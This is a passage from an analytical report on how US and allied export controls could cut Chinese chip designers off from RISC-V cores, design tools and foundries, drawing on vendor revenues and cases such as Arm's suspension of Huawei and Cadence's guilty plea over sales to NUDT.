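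Andes earns money in much the same way. The revenue figures come from Stock Analysis' *Andes Technology Corporation (LUX:ANDS)*, and the last column follows from the export rules.

| Part of the sale | Andes's revenue in 2024 | If a government refuses permission |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | NT$925 million (67%) | A new customer gets no core; an existing one keeps the RTL it has |
| Royalty | NT$284 million (21%) | Can continue, because the payment transfers no technology to the customer |
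| Maintenance | NT$170 million (12%) | Fixes, new versions and private advice stop |

An export refusal does the most damage at the start of a project, because a company that already has the RTL can keep making chips from it if its contract allows. Sending the design abroad or passing it to another company may still need a new licence. Financial sanctions would be harsher, since they could also block the royalty payments.

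An existing customer is most exposed when its support runs out. SpacemiT took about three years to develop the V100, so one year of support on a similar project would end long before the chip was ready, and renewing it could require an export licence. Without support, the customer would have to fix errors in the core on its own, like a company using XiangShan. It could do this with readable RTL, but it would be very difficult with a finished layout. Some core licences also cover only one chip, which would leave the customer without a core for its next product.

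### Andes

Taiwan accounted for 38% of Andes's revenue in 2024, the United States for 31% and China for 23%, according to Andes Technology (2025). Sales in China were NT$323 million out of NT$1.38 billion. They grew 19% that year while total revenue grew 31%, so China's share must have been about 26% in 2023.

Andes' revenue rose another 7% in 2025 to NT$1.48 billion, but the company lost NT$415 million, according to Stock Analysis' *Andes Technology Income Statement*. The statement doesn't split revenue by region, but if China's share stayed the same, about NT$345 million came from there. Growth may have picked up in 2026. Washinmura's *Andes Technology Feb 2026 Revenue* (2026) gives NT$90 million for February, up 12% from a year earlier, and PR Times' *【晶心科】2026年04月營收* (2026) gives NT$107 million for April, up 23%. One large licence can change a month's total, so two months are weak evidence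 of a trend.

A ban on sales to China would hurt Andes more than China's 23% share of its revenue suggests, because delivering another copy of a core costs almost nothing and nearly all the lost revenue would add to its losses. Andes already spends 87% of its revenue on research and development. At 2025 levels, losing the whole Chinese market would raise its operating loss from NT$420 million to about NT$765 million, unless it cut costs. Taiwan's government would have to accept that damage to a local company while Chinese vendors picked up its customers.

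Customers can change vendors more easily with RISC-V than with a proprietary instruction set. In *For Automakers, RISC-V Isn't Just About Ownership* (Wasson, 2026), an executive at the core vendor MIPS advises carmakers to choose an instruction set that lets them change suppliers and reuse their software. Custom instructions make switching harder. Andes sells a tool called ACE for adding them and says over 80% of its AI customers use it heavily. A customer whose software relied on such instructions would have to recreate them on another core or rewrite the software.

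### SiFive and its Chinese customers

SiFive, a private company, raised $400 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $3.65 billion, according to SiFive (2026). Atreides Management led the round, and Nvidia, Apollo and T. Rowe Price also took part. SK hynix and the venture arms of Qualcomm and Intel invested in an earlier round. SiliconANGLE's *RISC-V chip design startup SiFive nabs $400M investment* (2026) puts SiFive's total outside funding at more than $760 million.

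SiFive says customers have used its IP in more than 500 designs, but it doesn't say how many of those are Chinese. The Next Web (2026) reports that SiFive's chief executive, Patrick Little, called the April funding round the last before a stock market listing. A prospectus for the listing would normally give sales by region and describe the risk from export controls, so it could provide the first solid figure for SiFive's business in China.

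SiFive is now concentrating on data centres. Its BigSky server is a development machine for cloud companies, software firms and chip designers who want to move their programs to RISC-V (Li, 2026, *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers*). SiFive also sells smaller cores, including the new P570 Gen 3, which is for consumer devices and supports RVA23. Its April announcement is about hyperscale customers (very large cloud companies) and doesn't mention China.

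Sophgo and the Beijing chip company ESWIN Computing have both used SiFive cores. ESWIN Computing (2024) announced with SiFive that its EIC77 chips combine SiFive cores, graphics from the British firm Imagination, and ESWIN's own AI processor. ESWIN's draft Hong Kong prospectus, citing the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, says it was China's largest supplier of mass-produced RISC-V control chips by units sold in 2024. But ESWIN also has its own 32-bit and 64-bit cores, so its total sales are a poor guide to how much it buys from SiFive.

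StarFive began in 2018 as SiFive's Chinese affiliate, and its JH7110 chip uses SiFive's U74 cores, but the two companies now compete. StarFive's Dubhe-100 server core, launched in August 2026, supports RVA23 and comes in groups of up to four cores. Design & Reuse's *StarFive Launches Server-Class RISC-V IP* reports that StarFive also sells an on-chip network that can join up to 256 cores on one die, an interrupt controller, and a unit that controls how devices access memory. An unnamed customer is already designing a server processor with the core, and StarFive offers to customize the design for each customer.

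If Dubhe-100 contains any unpublished SiFive code, StarFive could need a US export licence to pass that code to some Chinese customers. StarFive's history with SiFive doesn't bring the core under US law if StarFive wrote it independently.

### Other core vendors

Alibaba's T-Head licenses XuanTie cores newer than the four it has published, such as the C920v2, which Sophgo uses in its SG2044 server processor. Nuclei, a smaller Chinese vendor backed by Xiaomi, sells designs ranging from microcontroller cores to 64-bit cores that run Linux. It has begun the process of listing its shares, according to DIGITIMES's *Xiaomi-backed Nuclei Sys tests public markets with RISC-V expansion still costly* (2026). Its gross margin is above 80%, but it spends more on research and development than it earns in revenue. A foreign vendor's withdrawal would help Nuclei considerably, because extra customers add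 revenue without adding much cost.

VeriSilicon agreed in September 2025 to buy 97% of Nuclei. A broker's report that month, *国产算力卖铲人，受益 ASIC 定制趋势* (2025), predicted that the purchase would give VeriSilicon the processor cores missing from its range. The deal collapsed in December. VeriSilicon's notice to shareholders attributes the end of the talks to Nuclei's management and the sellers, while TrendForce's *China A-Share Firms Reportedly Scrap 20+ M&A Deals in Nov–Dec* (2025) cites disagreement over key terms. Wu's *VeriSilicon responds to the termination of the acquisition of Nuclei Smart Fusion* (2025) reports that VeriSilicon told investors its RISC-V plans hadn't changed. But the six types of processor IP in its annual report don't include a general-purpose CPU, so its customers must get CPU cores elsewhere.

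Outside China, chip makers have been buying independent core vendors. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, bought MIPS in 2025. Qualcomm bought Ventana, which designed server cores, in December 2025. In October 2026 it bought Akeana, an American start-up that had developed a server-class test chip with Samsung's foundry, according to ETNews's *퀄컴, 삼성 파운드리 협력사 '아키아나' 인수* (2026). Qualcomm makes its own chips and has little reason to license its best cores to competitors, so Chinese companies may lose suppliers to takeovers as well as to export controls.

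| Vendor | Based in | Ownership | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiFive | United States | Private, listing planned | Embedded to data-centre cores |
| Tenstorrent | United States and Canada | Private | Ascalon cores and its own AI chips |
| MIPS | United States | GlobalFoundries | Cores for cars and industry |
| Akeana | United States | Qualcomm | Future licensing uncertain |
| Andes | Taiwan | Listed in Taiwan | Controller cores to 64-bit out-of-order clusters |
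| Codasip | Germany (founded in the Czech Republic) | Sought a buyer in 2025 | Cores and tools for customising them |
| T-Head | China | Alibaba | XuanTie cores, some of them public |
| Nuclei | China | Private, listing under way | Controller to 64-bit Linux cores |
| StarFive | China | Private | Server cores and on-chip networks |

### Design services

A design-services firm prepares a chip's layout and often orders the finished chips from the foundry. VeriSilicon, the largest such firm in this comparison by Chinese sales, had revenue of RMB 3.15 billion in 2025, 67% of it from mainland China.

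That total overstates how much engineering Chinese companies bought. Production accounted for 47% of it, and most of that money went on to foundries and to packaging and testing firms. Design work brought in 28% and IP the remaining 25%. VeriSilicon makes only chips that it has helped to design, according to its July 2026 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. A customer that lost the company would therefore have to replace both VeriSilicon's engineers and whoever dealt with the foundry.

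VeriSilicon has 1,839 research and development staff and has completed chips on processes as advanced as 4 nanometres. Between January and late April 2026, the company took new orders worth RMB 8.24 billion, more than in the whole of 2025, and 91% of them were for AI computing, according to 芯原 (2026). VeriSilicon has no controlling shareholder. China's state chip fund held 6.6% of the company in December 2025, when the fund announced plans to sell up to about a quarter of that stake.

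VeriSilicon is based in China but still depends on the United States. Its main suppliers of design tools and outside IP are Synopsys and Cadence, and it warns investors that losing both would harm the business. It also warns that if the United States put it on the Entity List, its American and Cayman subsidiaries could no longer sell it products containing technology patented in the United States. That warning is imprecise, because an American patent doesn't by itself bring an item under the EAR. But the risk is real, because VeriSilicon bought the American graphics designer Vivante in 2016, and any unpublished technology that Vivante developed in the United States is subject to US law.

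The foundry rule, which BIS introduced in January 2025 and tightened in November 2026, is a more immediate problem for VeriSilicon. The company has its headquarters in China, so it can't overcome the presumption that a chip on an advanced process is an AI chip. If BIS treats VeriSilicon as the designer, this applies even when its customer is American or European. VeriSilicon advertises that it isn't tied to one foundry, and its IP is available on Samsung, TSMC and SMIC processes. It doesn't name its suppliers, the largest of which accounted for 28.5% of its purchases in 2025, so outsiders can't work out how much of its order book depends on foundries that follow the American rule.

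Alchip, in Taiwan, specialises in high-performance server chips (Negi, 2026). Its 2025 revenue was $992 million, down 38% from the year before, according to BriefGlance's *Alchip Technologies Reports Mixed 2025 Results, Forecasts 2026 Growth on 3nm Expansion*. Alchip Technologies attributes 78% of that revenue to North America and 8% to the Asia-Pacific region, excluding Japan. If China falls within that region, Alchip earned at most $79 million in China. The company expected more revenue from China in 2026. In 2024 its general manager, Johnny Shen, told investors that a Chinese car chip would enter volume production that year, according to 魏志豪's report for the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網.

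GUC and Faraday, also Taiwanese, do similar work, but each has close ties to one foundry. TSMC is GUC's largest shareholder, and Faraday grew out of UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry. VeriSilicon says such ties usually bring lower prices. Without comparable regional figures for GUC and Faraday, the four companies can't be ranked by their dependence on China. A Chinese company using an older process could also turn to Brite Semiconductor of Shanghai, although its annual report summary, 灿芯股份 (2026), shows a loss for 2025.

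### Customers, cores and affiliates

VeriSilicon identifies its five largest customers only by number. The top two accounted for 31% of its revenue in 2025, and for 60% of its production business. If the United States later restricts either one, VeriSilicon could lose a large part of its sales at once, and investors couldn't have known from the accounts that the restricted company was a major customer.

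The core inside a chip is just as hard to trace. ESWIN's prospectus says it has sold more than 130 kinds of chip to over 110 customers, but a count of RISC-V products doesn't show which use SiFive cores and which use ESWIN's own. A company that uses XiangShan pays no licence fee, so its choice doesn't appear in any vendor's revenue. A fall in foreign core vendors' sales in China could therefore mean that companies have switched to Chinese or open cores, or that they have started fewer projects.

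Regional figures may also misstate how much a vendor sells to Chinese companies. VeriSilicon usually signs contracts with foreign customers through its foreign subsidiaries, and it counts Hong Kong as foreign. A mainland company that ordered through a Hong Kong or Singapore affiliate could therefore appear in VeriSilicon's overseas sales. Conversely, a core bought by an American company's Shanghai office could be counted as a sale to China. Andes's 23% is the best available figure for a foreign RISC-V vendor's dependence on China, but the true share could be higher or lower depending on how Andes assigns such customers.

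### Who could fill a gap

Four companies, Arm, Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave, had 75% of the $8.5 billion in worldwide sales of all semiconductor IP in 2024, according to *国产算力卖铲人，受益 ASIC 定制趋势*, which estimates that Chinese suppliers meet less than a tenth of China's needs. VeriSilicon, which ranks first among mainland IP vendors, had IP revenue of about $100 million that year, a little over 1% of the world market.

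If SiFive and Andes both stopped selling RISC-V cores to China, buyers there could turn to Chinese vendors, several of which already have cores to sell. A server company could ask StarFive or Alibaba for a core, or start from the XiangShan design, and a maker of small controllers could go to Nuclei. The replacement might be slower or have a shorter record in finished products, and the Chinese vendors might struggle to support many new customers at once.

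Fewer firms offer design services for the newest processes. Shen counted only five visible suppliers of custom AI chips, all American or Taiwanese: Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, GUC and his own company, Alchip. He had an interest in making the field look small, and he left out VeriSilicon despite its 4-nanometre experience. A Chinese designer cut off from the Taiwanese firms would mainly lose their knowledge of TSMC's processes, which is of little use if TSMC can't deliver the chips. For a chip made at SMIC, the designer would do better with a firm that knows SMIC's processes, and VeriSilicon already has IP for SMIC's 28-, 40- and 55-nanometre ones.

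Interface designs, which connect a chip to memory, storage and other chips, look harder to replace than cores. Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave, which Qualcomm has bought, are strong in this field. In its annual report, VeriSilicon rates most of its processor research as advanced by international standards, but its interface research as advanced only by domestic ones. It has working silicon for UCIe, a connection between dies in the same package, and has sent a design for a high-speed serial link to be manufactured. It also aims to develop an interface for LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones. A server processor needs DDR5 and PCI Express, so a Chinese company that lost its American suppliers would probably find a new core sooner than a good replacement for those two interfaces.

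## Cases in which a layer was withheld

No government appears to have publicly blocked the delivery of a RISC-V core to a Chinese company. The closest evidence comes from five cases involving Arm cores, American design tools and chips made by TSMC. Suppliers usually stopped within days of deciding that a restriction applied, but their customers could keep working with the designs and software they already had. Losing a foundry was worse because it cut off the supply of new chips.

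These cases are natural experiments only in a loose sense. Huawei, for example, lost Arm and several American suppliers at about the same time, so nobody can measure the effect of losing Arm alone.

### Arm and Huawei in 2019

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and Arm told its staff on 16 May to suspend business with the company. BBC's *Huawei*, which draws on internal memos, reports that the suspension covered "all active contracts, support entitlements, and any pending engagements". Arm's engineers couldn't send Huawei code or updates, or discuss technical matters with it. At industry events, they had to politely decline to discuss the business with Huawei employees. Arm warned them they could be personally liable for breaking the rules.

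Arm, a British company, acted because it believed its designs contained US-origin technology. Four days later the US government relaxed some of the restrictions for 90 days, but Arm thought the reprieve didn't apply to it. It was unclear at the time whether the Commerce Department had advised Arm or Arm was relying on its own reading of the rules.

Huawei had two kinds of licence from Arm. An architecture licence allows a company to design its own cores to Arm's instruction set, while a core licence supplies a design that Arm has already made. Counterpoint Research's *ARM Officially Announces It Will Continue to Supply Huawei and HiSilicon* (2019) describes Huawei's licence for the Armv8 architecture as perpetual. The suspension therefore affected some of Huawei's work much more than the rest:

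| What Huawei had from Arm | Effect of the suspension | Closest RISC-V equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Right to design its own Armv8 cores | None | The RISC-V specification, which needs no licence |
| Designs in finished chips | Huawei could keep making the chips | RTL that a core vendor has already delivered |
| Designs for unfinished chips | Possible restart | A core that the customer is still adapting |
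| Updates and technical help | Stopped | A core vendor's maintenance contract |

A source at Arm told the BBC that the Kirin 985, a phone processor due later that year, would probably be unaffected, but that Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, would probably have to rebuild the next version from scratch. One analyst called the loss of Arm an "insurmountable obstacle" for Huawei.

His view was never tested, because on 25 September Arm confirmed that it would continue to supply Huawei and HiSilicon, as TechNode (2019) reported. Arm had reviewed the origin of its architectures and concluded that Armv8-A and its successor came from the United Kingdom, according to South China Morning Post's *UK chip software company ARM says it will keep working with Chinese*. But Arm also said that several of its other products were of US origin, so its finding didn't clear every core for delivery to Huawei.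 If an American team designs a core, that core could be of US origin even though it follows a British instruction set.

If the suspension ran from the first instruction to that announcement, it lasted 132 days. The marketing director of Arm China, Arm's joint venture with Chinese investors, told reporters in September that the two companies had never suspended supplies. The May memos are better evidence of what Arm told its staff than the director's claim, and Arm said at the time that it was complying with the new restrictions. The memos don't show how strictly the staff obeyed, or for how long.

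Huawei stayed with Arm's architecture, for which it held a perpetual licence. It had already designed its own cores for its Kunpeng server processors, so it depended less on Arm's engineers than most customers did. In 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. The Arm licence did not protect Huawei from losing access to manufacturing.

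A Chinese RISC-V designer starts in a better position than Huawei did, because it doesn't need permission to use the instruction set. Its position is worse than Huawei's if it depends on SiFive, which designs its cores in California and can hardly claim that they are of non-US origin. Andes is more like Arm, in that it might eventually conclude that its Taiwanese cores were outside US law, but its lawyers could tell the engineers to stop answering the designer's emails while they worked that out. Four months without answers would be a serious problem for a customer close to tape-out.

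### Neoverse V: a sale that Arm didn't try to make

In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba couldn't buy Arm's fastest server cores, the Neoverse V series. Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would refuse to license the export, according to Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022). This was the first known case of Arm deciding it couldn't export its most advanced designs to China. The decision affected two cores, the V1 and the newer V2.

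Arm withheld the technology without either government refusing a licence, because it needed a licence and did not expect to get one. When it prepared to sell shares in 2023, it again told investors that it was "unlikely" to get a licence for its fastest Neoverse processor (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). Official figures on refused licences would not include a case like this.

Reports differ on which rule was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *China's Access to Arm's Advanced Chip Designs Limited by U.S. Export Controls* points to the American limits on Chinese supercomputers and says that regulators consider the V series American technology. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, points to controls connected with the Wassenaar list. The second explanation is more convincing because the supercomputer rule concerns complete machines, while Arm told investors that the core itself "meets or exceeds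 performance thresholds" in both countries, according to eeNews Europe's *ARM flags Neoverse risk of China technology restrictions*. This suggests that the rule was 3E002, whose limit the V1 exceeds.

Alibaba already had a substitute in its 128-core Yitian 710 server processor, announced in 2021, which used an Arm core from outside the V series. The refusal therefore didn't force Alibaba to redesign that chip, but it limited what the company could put in the next one. Tom's Hardware notes that Amazon was already using V-series cores in its own cloud processors, which gave it an advantage over Alibaba. An engineer at T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, complained to the Financial Times that Western companies "won't sell good products to us even if we have money".

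Alibaba continued to develop RISC-V cores and launched the XuanTie C950 in March 2026. Arm's refusal gave Alibaba another reason to continue with RISC-V, but it can't have been the reason Alibaba started, because T-Head had already published the C910, an earlier core in the same family, in 2021.

The restriction on the V series is still in place after four years. Flaherty reports in *Farewell Cortex as ARM looks to product rebranding and China risks* that the British government tightened its export controls on high-performance cores in May 2025 to match the American ones. Flaherty also reports that, despite the V series restriction, Arm China accounted for 17% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2025, which comes to at least $680 million. Arm had met some of the demand for faster processors by licensing cores below the export thresholds.

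Chinese companies can still buy V-series cores inside Arm's own server processor. In June 2026 Arm named TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a customer for the processor, according to The Standard's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, said the United States would struggle to set thresholds for such processors like those it set for Nvidia's AI chips, and "would have to limit everything."

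Alibaba's loss of Arm's Neoverse V is the best guide to what would happen to a wide-vector RISC-V core from SiFive or Codasip. The vendor might never apply for a licence, and its Chinese customers would probably move to the next core down. They could also choose Chinese cores or XiangShan, which would give them more options than Alibaba had within Arm's range. A long ban on one fast RISC-V core would therefore probably harm them less than losing Neoverse V harmed Alibaba, except in scientific computing, where the vector units matter most.

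### Five weeks without new design tools

In May 2025 BIS required licences for almost all EDA sales to China by sending "is informed" letters to three suppliers. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can send one without first publishing a rule. Previous letters had mostly named particular customers, but these named China as a whole, which Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) calls a novel use of such letters.

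Cadence disclosed the terms of its letter in a public filing. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the letter covered software under 3D991 and technology under 3E991 whenever a party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. BIS cited the risk of military use. In *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, Hemmelgarn (2025) announced that the Siemens software company he runs had received its notice on 23 May and restricted access to items under the same two codes.

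The inclusion of 3E991 matters for RISC-V because many licensed cores fall under it. Synopsys was selling its own RISC-V cores at the time, under the name ARC-V. If its letter had the same terms as Cadence's, Synopsys would have needed a licence to deliver an ordinary ARC-V core to China. That makes the letters the nearest thing to a ban on RISC-V cores so far. SiFive isn't known to have received one, so its own 3E991 cores could still go to civilian customers, though BIS could have restricted those sales too by sending SiFive a fourth letter.

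The suppliers had almost no time to prepare. Synopsys's managers told investors that they hadn't heard from BIS and confirmed their forecast for the year. The letter arrived the next day, according to Finviz's *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice*. Synopsys withdrew the forecast on 29 May, the day it received the letter (Synopsys, 2025). Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025) reported that the company also halted sales in China.

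On 2 July BIS withdrew the letter with immediate effect, and Synopsys began restoring its customers' access (Synopsys, 2025). The ban on Synopsys had lasted 34 days.

Chinese engineers could keep using the tools on their own computers during those weeks, but suppliers couldn't send them updates, patches or other services. A company in the middle of a three-year project lost support for about 3% of its schedule, while one that needed a fix before it could finish a layout might have had to postpone tape-out. No customer had time to replace a full set of tools, so the episode doesn't show how well Chinese alternatives would have worked.

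The suppliers had more at stake. China accounts for roughly 12% of Synopsys's revenue, according to Finviz. *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M Over China Export* (Bacic, 2025) reports that Cadence earned $573 million there in its 2024 financial year, out of a total of $4.64 billion. At that rate, five or six weeks of Chinese sales were worth $55 million to $66 million. This is the revenue exposed to the ban, some of which Cadence could recover when sales resumed. That September, Synopsys reported that its IP business had fallen short of expectations, partly because of disruption to new Chinese chip projects. A customer that can't count on deliveries may put off starting a chip, and the supplier then loses sales that don't come back when the ban ends.

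Kirkland & Ellis connected the letters to American negotiations with China over rare earth minerals, and predicted that the government might withdraw them if relations improved. The risk of military use can't have changed much in the five weeks before the government withdrew the letters, which suggests that they were partly a bargaining tool. A company that plans to design its next chip with American tools therefore depends on trade diplomacy as well as on its own conduct.

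### Cadence and the defence university

In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy in an export case over its sales to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). BIS had listed the university in February 2015 for using American processors in the Tianhe supercomputers, which US officials believed supported nuclear weapons work, but Cadence supplied it until September 2020.

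The university bought through an alias, the Central South CAD Center. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary recorded a nonexistent address for the customer, 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. The university's campus includes 54 Deya Road. Three months after the listing, an employee told colleagues to be careful about what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians installed equipment on the campus, and one described the site as military. In 2020, a credit manager said there was "literally nothing" about the company in English. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to it.

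The order lists 56 transactions worth $45.3 million:

| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million | Mainly 3B991 |
| EDA hardware and related software, lent | 22 | $9.9 million | 3B991, 3D991 and EAR99 |
| EDA software | 17 | $2.6 million | 3D991 and EAR99 |
| Chip design IP | 7 | $10.8 million | 3E991 |

Hardware made up about 70% of the total. Some of it was probably emulators, since an employee who priced the removal of nine machines worried about delays to emulator installations for other customers. Most of the IP deals were worth between $1.2 million and $2.4 million, and one for $300,000 was only attempted. The order doesn't identify the designs. They may have included processor cores, but Cadence also sells the memory and PCI Express interfaces that a server chip needs.

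Software was only 6% of the value, although layout software is among the hardest things for a Chinese designer to replace. An item's price is therefore a poor guide to how much a government gains by withholding it. Cadence's sales team also planned strong "backend" (layout) support for a 7-nanometre project at the university, and this kind of help doesn't appear as a separate item in the totals.

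Cadence could have sold all of these items to an ordinary civilian company in China without a licence, so the sales were violations only because of who the customer was. When Cadence's American lawyers stopped sales to the alias in 2020, the company transferred the software and IP contracts to Phytium, a Chinese processor designer. Cadence employees described the alias and Phytium as "the same customer". The United States listed Phytium in April 2021.

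In the same case, Huawei and SMIC kept downloading Cadence software after BIS had listed them. Huawei did so until April 2021, nearly two years after its listing. Cadence hadn't closed their access to its download system, but it had stopped sending them licence keys, so they couldn't use most of what they had downloaded. A vendor that sends readable RTL has no such protection, because the customer can open the file without a key.

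Cadence agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of over $95 million. The two agencies credited part of each payment against the other, which brought the total to just over $140 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The company therefore paid about three times the value of the illegal sales, or a quarter of its Chinese revenue in 2024. It must also audit its export controls twice, with the second audit due in March 2028.

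The prosecution came ten years after the listing. The case is weak evidence of whether the university could have managed without Cadence, because Cadence kept supplying it. The university bought through an alias for more than five years, which suggests that it found the American products worth the trouble. It may have had alternatives. In 2016, when Cadence held back new hardware over an unpaid bill, Cadence's vice president for the Asia-Pacific region complained in an email that the company was losing the business to competitors. Cadence's main competitors were also under US jurisdiction at the time. Restricting one American supplier would have helped another, which BIS avoided in May 2025 by writing to all three.

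### Sophgo and the dies in a Huawei processor

Sophgo, the Chinese company that designed the SG2042 and SG2044 server processors, is the only RISC-V chip designer in the five cases. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had been barred from supplying Huawei for four years. News reports linked the die to an order from Sophgo, and TSMC stopped shipments to the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

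In January 2025 the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List, which ended the company's routine access to American cores, tools and advice. TSMC, its foundry, had cut it off about three months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security described that round of listings, which covered 14 entities in China and two in Singapore, as related to its new due diligence rule for foundries.

The dies were for an AI processor, and no public evidence connects them to Sophgo's RISC-V products. But the listing covers the whole company, so its RISC-V engineers face the same restrictions. They can still license T-Head's cores or download XiangShan. Researchers in Germany published tests of the SG2044 in 2026, so at least one of Sophgo's newer RISC-V processors reached users abroad. The tests don't show whether Sophgo could still have the chip made.

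A chip with SiFive cores would be a better test, and Sophgo announced one in 2023, the SG2380, with 16 P670 cores. But if the SG2380 never goes on sale, that won't show whether the loss of SiFive or of TSMC was decisive, because Sophgo lost normal access to both within a few months. Sophgo could have replaced the SiFive cores with T-Head's by redesigning the chip. To replace TSMC, it would have had to find another foundry willing to accept a listed customer, and then redo the layout for that foundry's process.

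The affair had its largest effect on other companies, because one company's order in 2024 led to rules that now restrict Chinese designers who had nothing to do with it. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It concluded that chips below that number could also exceed the AI limits. For example, a customer could order a die just under the threshold and have a different company combine it with others in one package. BIS therefore adopted the presumption that advanced logic chips are AI chips, which it tightened in November 2026.

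No case from 2026 appears to have been about a RISC-V core itself. This is weak evidence of how often cores are withheld, because BIS doesn't normally publish its decisions on individual licences, and a vendor that decides not to apply has no reason to announce it.

### How fast and how lasting

| Case | What the customer lost | When supply stopped | How long | What the customer could still use |
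|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and Huawei | Arm's cores and support | At the time of the listing | About four months | Architecture licence and delivered designs |
| Neoverse V | Arm's fastest server cores | Before any sale | Since 2022 | Slower Arm cores, RISC-V |
| EDA letters | New tools, updates and some IP | On receipt of the letter | 34 days for Synopsys | Installed tools |
| Cadence and NUDT | EDA hardware, software and IP | Over five years after the listing | Since 2020 | Earlier deliveries |
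| Sophgo | TSMC's manufacturing, then American items | About three months before the listing | Since late 2024 | T-Head and open cores |

Suppliers reacted quickly to public attention or a direct order. Arm and Synopsys stopped at once, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo before the government required it to treat Sophgo as a listed company. But Cadence's Chinese sales staff, who earned commissions, kept selling for years to a customer that used a false name. A ban on SiFive's sales would probably work quickly against a well-known company such as Alibaba, but much less reliably against a buyer that could order through an unfamiliar affiliate.

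When a customer feels the effect of a legal order depends little on how quickly the order takes force. Huawei could keep manufacturing its existing chips, and Chinese engineers could keep running their installed tools. A RISC-V company that already held readable RTL could last even longer. A company cut off from its foundry would feel the effect as soon as its stock of chips ran out.

Two of the restrictions ended early for reasons that had little to do with the technology. Arm's lawyers reached a different view of its architecture, and relations between Washington and Beijing improved. The ban on Neoverse V has lasted because it is based on a technical threshold that several governments share. 3E002 already contains a similar limit on RISC-V cores. A restriction based on that limit would last longer than a letter to one vendor, but it would affect only the fastest cores.

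### Did the restrictions hasten Chinese substitutes?

One objection to these restrictions is that they encourage Chinese companies to stop buying foreign products. The motive exists. The semiconductor writer Doug O'Laughlin says in The China Project's *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech would be hard* that China wants a foundation for its chips that nobody can take away. Chen notes, in a Chinese website's summary of the Financial Times report on Neoverse V (titled *Financial Times*), that political tensions had already led some Chinese chip companies to consider RISC-V as an alternative to Arm.

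In its annual report for the year to March 2025, Arm warned investors that governments might require the use of another architecture to protect themselves against trade barriers. A year later, it added that competitors may be able to use AI tools to quickly convert software written for Arm's architecture. Software is one of the main reasons customers stay with Arm, so faster conversion would make it easier for them to cope with losing access to its architecture. Companies have to list every plausible risk in such reports, and neither warning shows that Arm has lost Chinese customers because of export controls.

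The timing of the cases only partly supports the objection. XiangShan and Alibaba's C910 predate the Neoverse V decision. Huawei kept using Arm's architecture after the suspension. In late 2019 the head of Arm China said that 95% of China's domestically made systems-on-chip used Arm technology, and Arm's Chinese revenue was still large five years later. The restrictions probably sped up projects that already existed, but it's unclear from the cases by how much, because China's government was promoting its own chip industry throughout.

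How much a restriction harms the country that imposes it depends on the layer. If BIS stopped SiFive from selling ordinary cores, Chinese vendors would gain a market and the delay to China would be small, because substitutes already exist. A foundry ban also gives Chinese suppliers more customers, but SMIC can't use the added revenue to buy the most advanced lithography machines. The delay is therefore longer, and the objection that the ban helps Chinese suppliers is weaker.

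On this argument, a short ban may be the worst choice. The EDA letters showed every Chinese chip company that American tools could disappear overnight, but BIS withdrew the letters before anyone had to finish a chip without those tools. A sensible company would have gone back to Synopsys or Cadence in July 2025 and also started testing a Chinese tool on a less important project.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, puts numbers on a similar dispute over AI chips. Its analysts estimate how many times more AI computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030:

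| US policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese companies renting US computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in either column. The objection is that enforcement itself would move China from the first column to the second. If it did, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies, and strict controls would only have given the United States a larger lead in the years before. Strict controls would reduce the 2030 lead only if they improved Chinese production by more than the whole difference between the two columns.

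## Policy analysis: where experts think leverage sits

Most analysts who have written about RISC-V think the United States would gain little by restricting work on the specification. Those who see leverage usually place it in design tools or chip manufacturing. Some members of Congress want Americans to need a licence before they work with Chinese engineers on RISC-V, and a few analysts would put export controls on high-performance cores. The case for the licence requirement depends largely on the idea that Chinese teams benefit from Americans' unpublished know-how, and nobody appears to have measured that benefit.

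### Licensing Americans who work on RISC-V

In October 2023 Representative Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, proposed requiring any American person or company to get an export licence before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V. His colleague Michael McCaul said China was using RISC-V to get around American dominance of the intellectual property needed to design chips. A Reuters story carried by Dawn reported both statements. According to The China Project, the proposal could cover even innovations Americans make freely available worldwide.

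Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that governments seldom regulate open discussion of technology but can do so, and that existing chip rules could help provide a legal basis. Ron Oleynik of the law firm Holland & Knight was more sceptical, telling The China Project that restricting RISC-V "goes against the entire U.S. export control regime", which generally does not restrict open technology. He thought the U.S. government might use sanctions instead.

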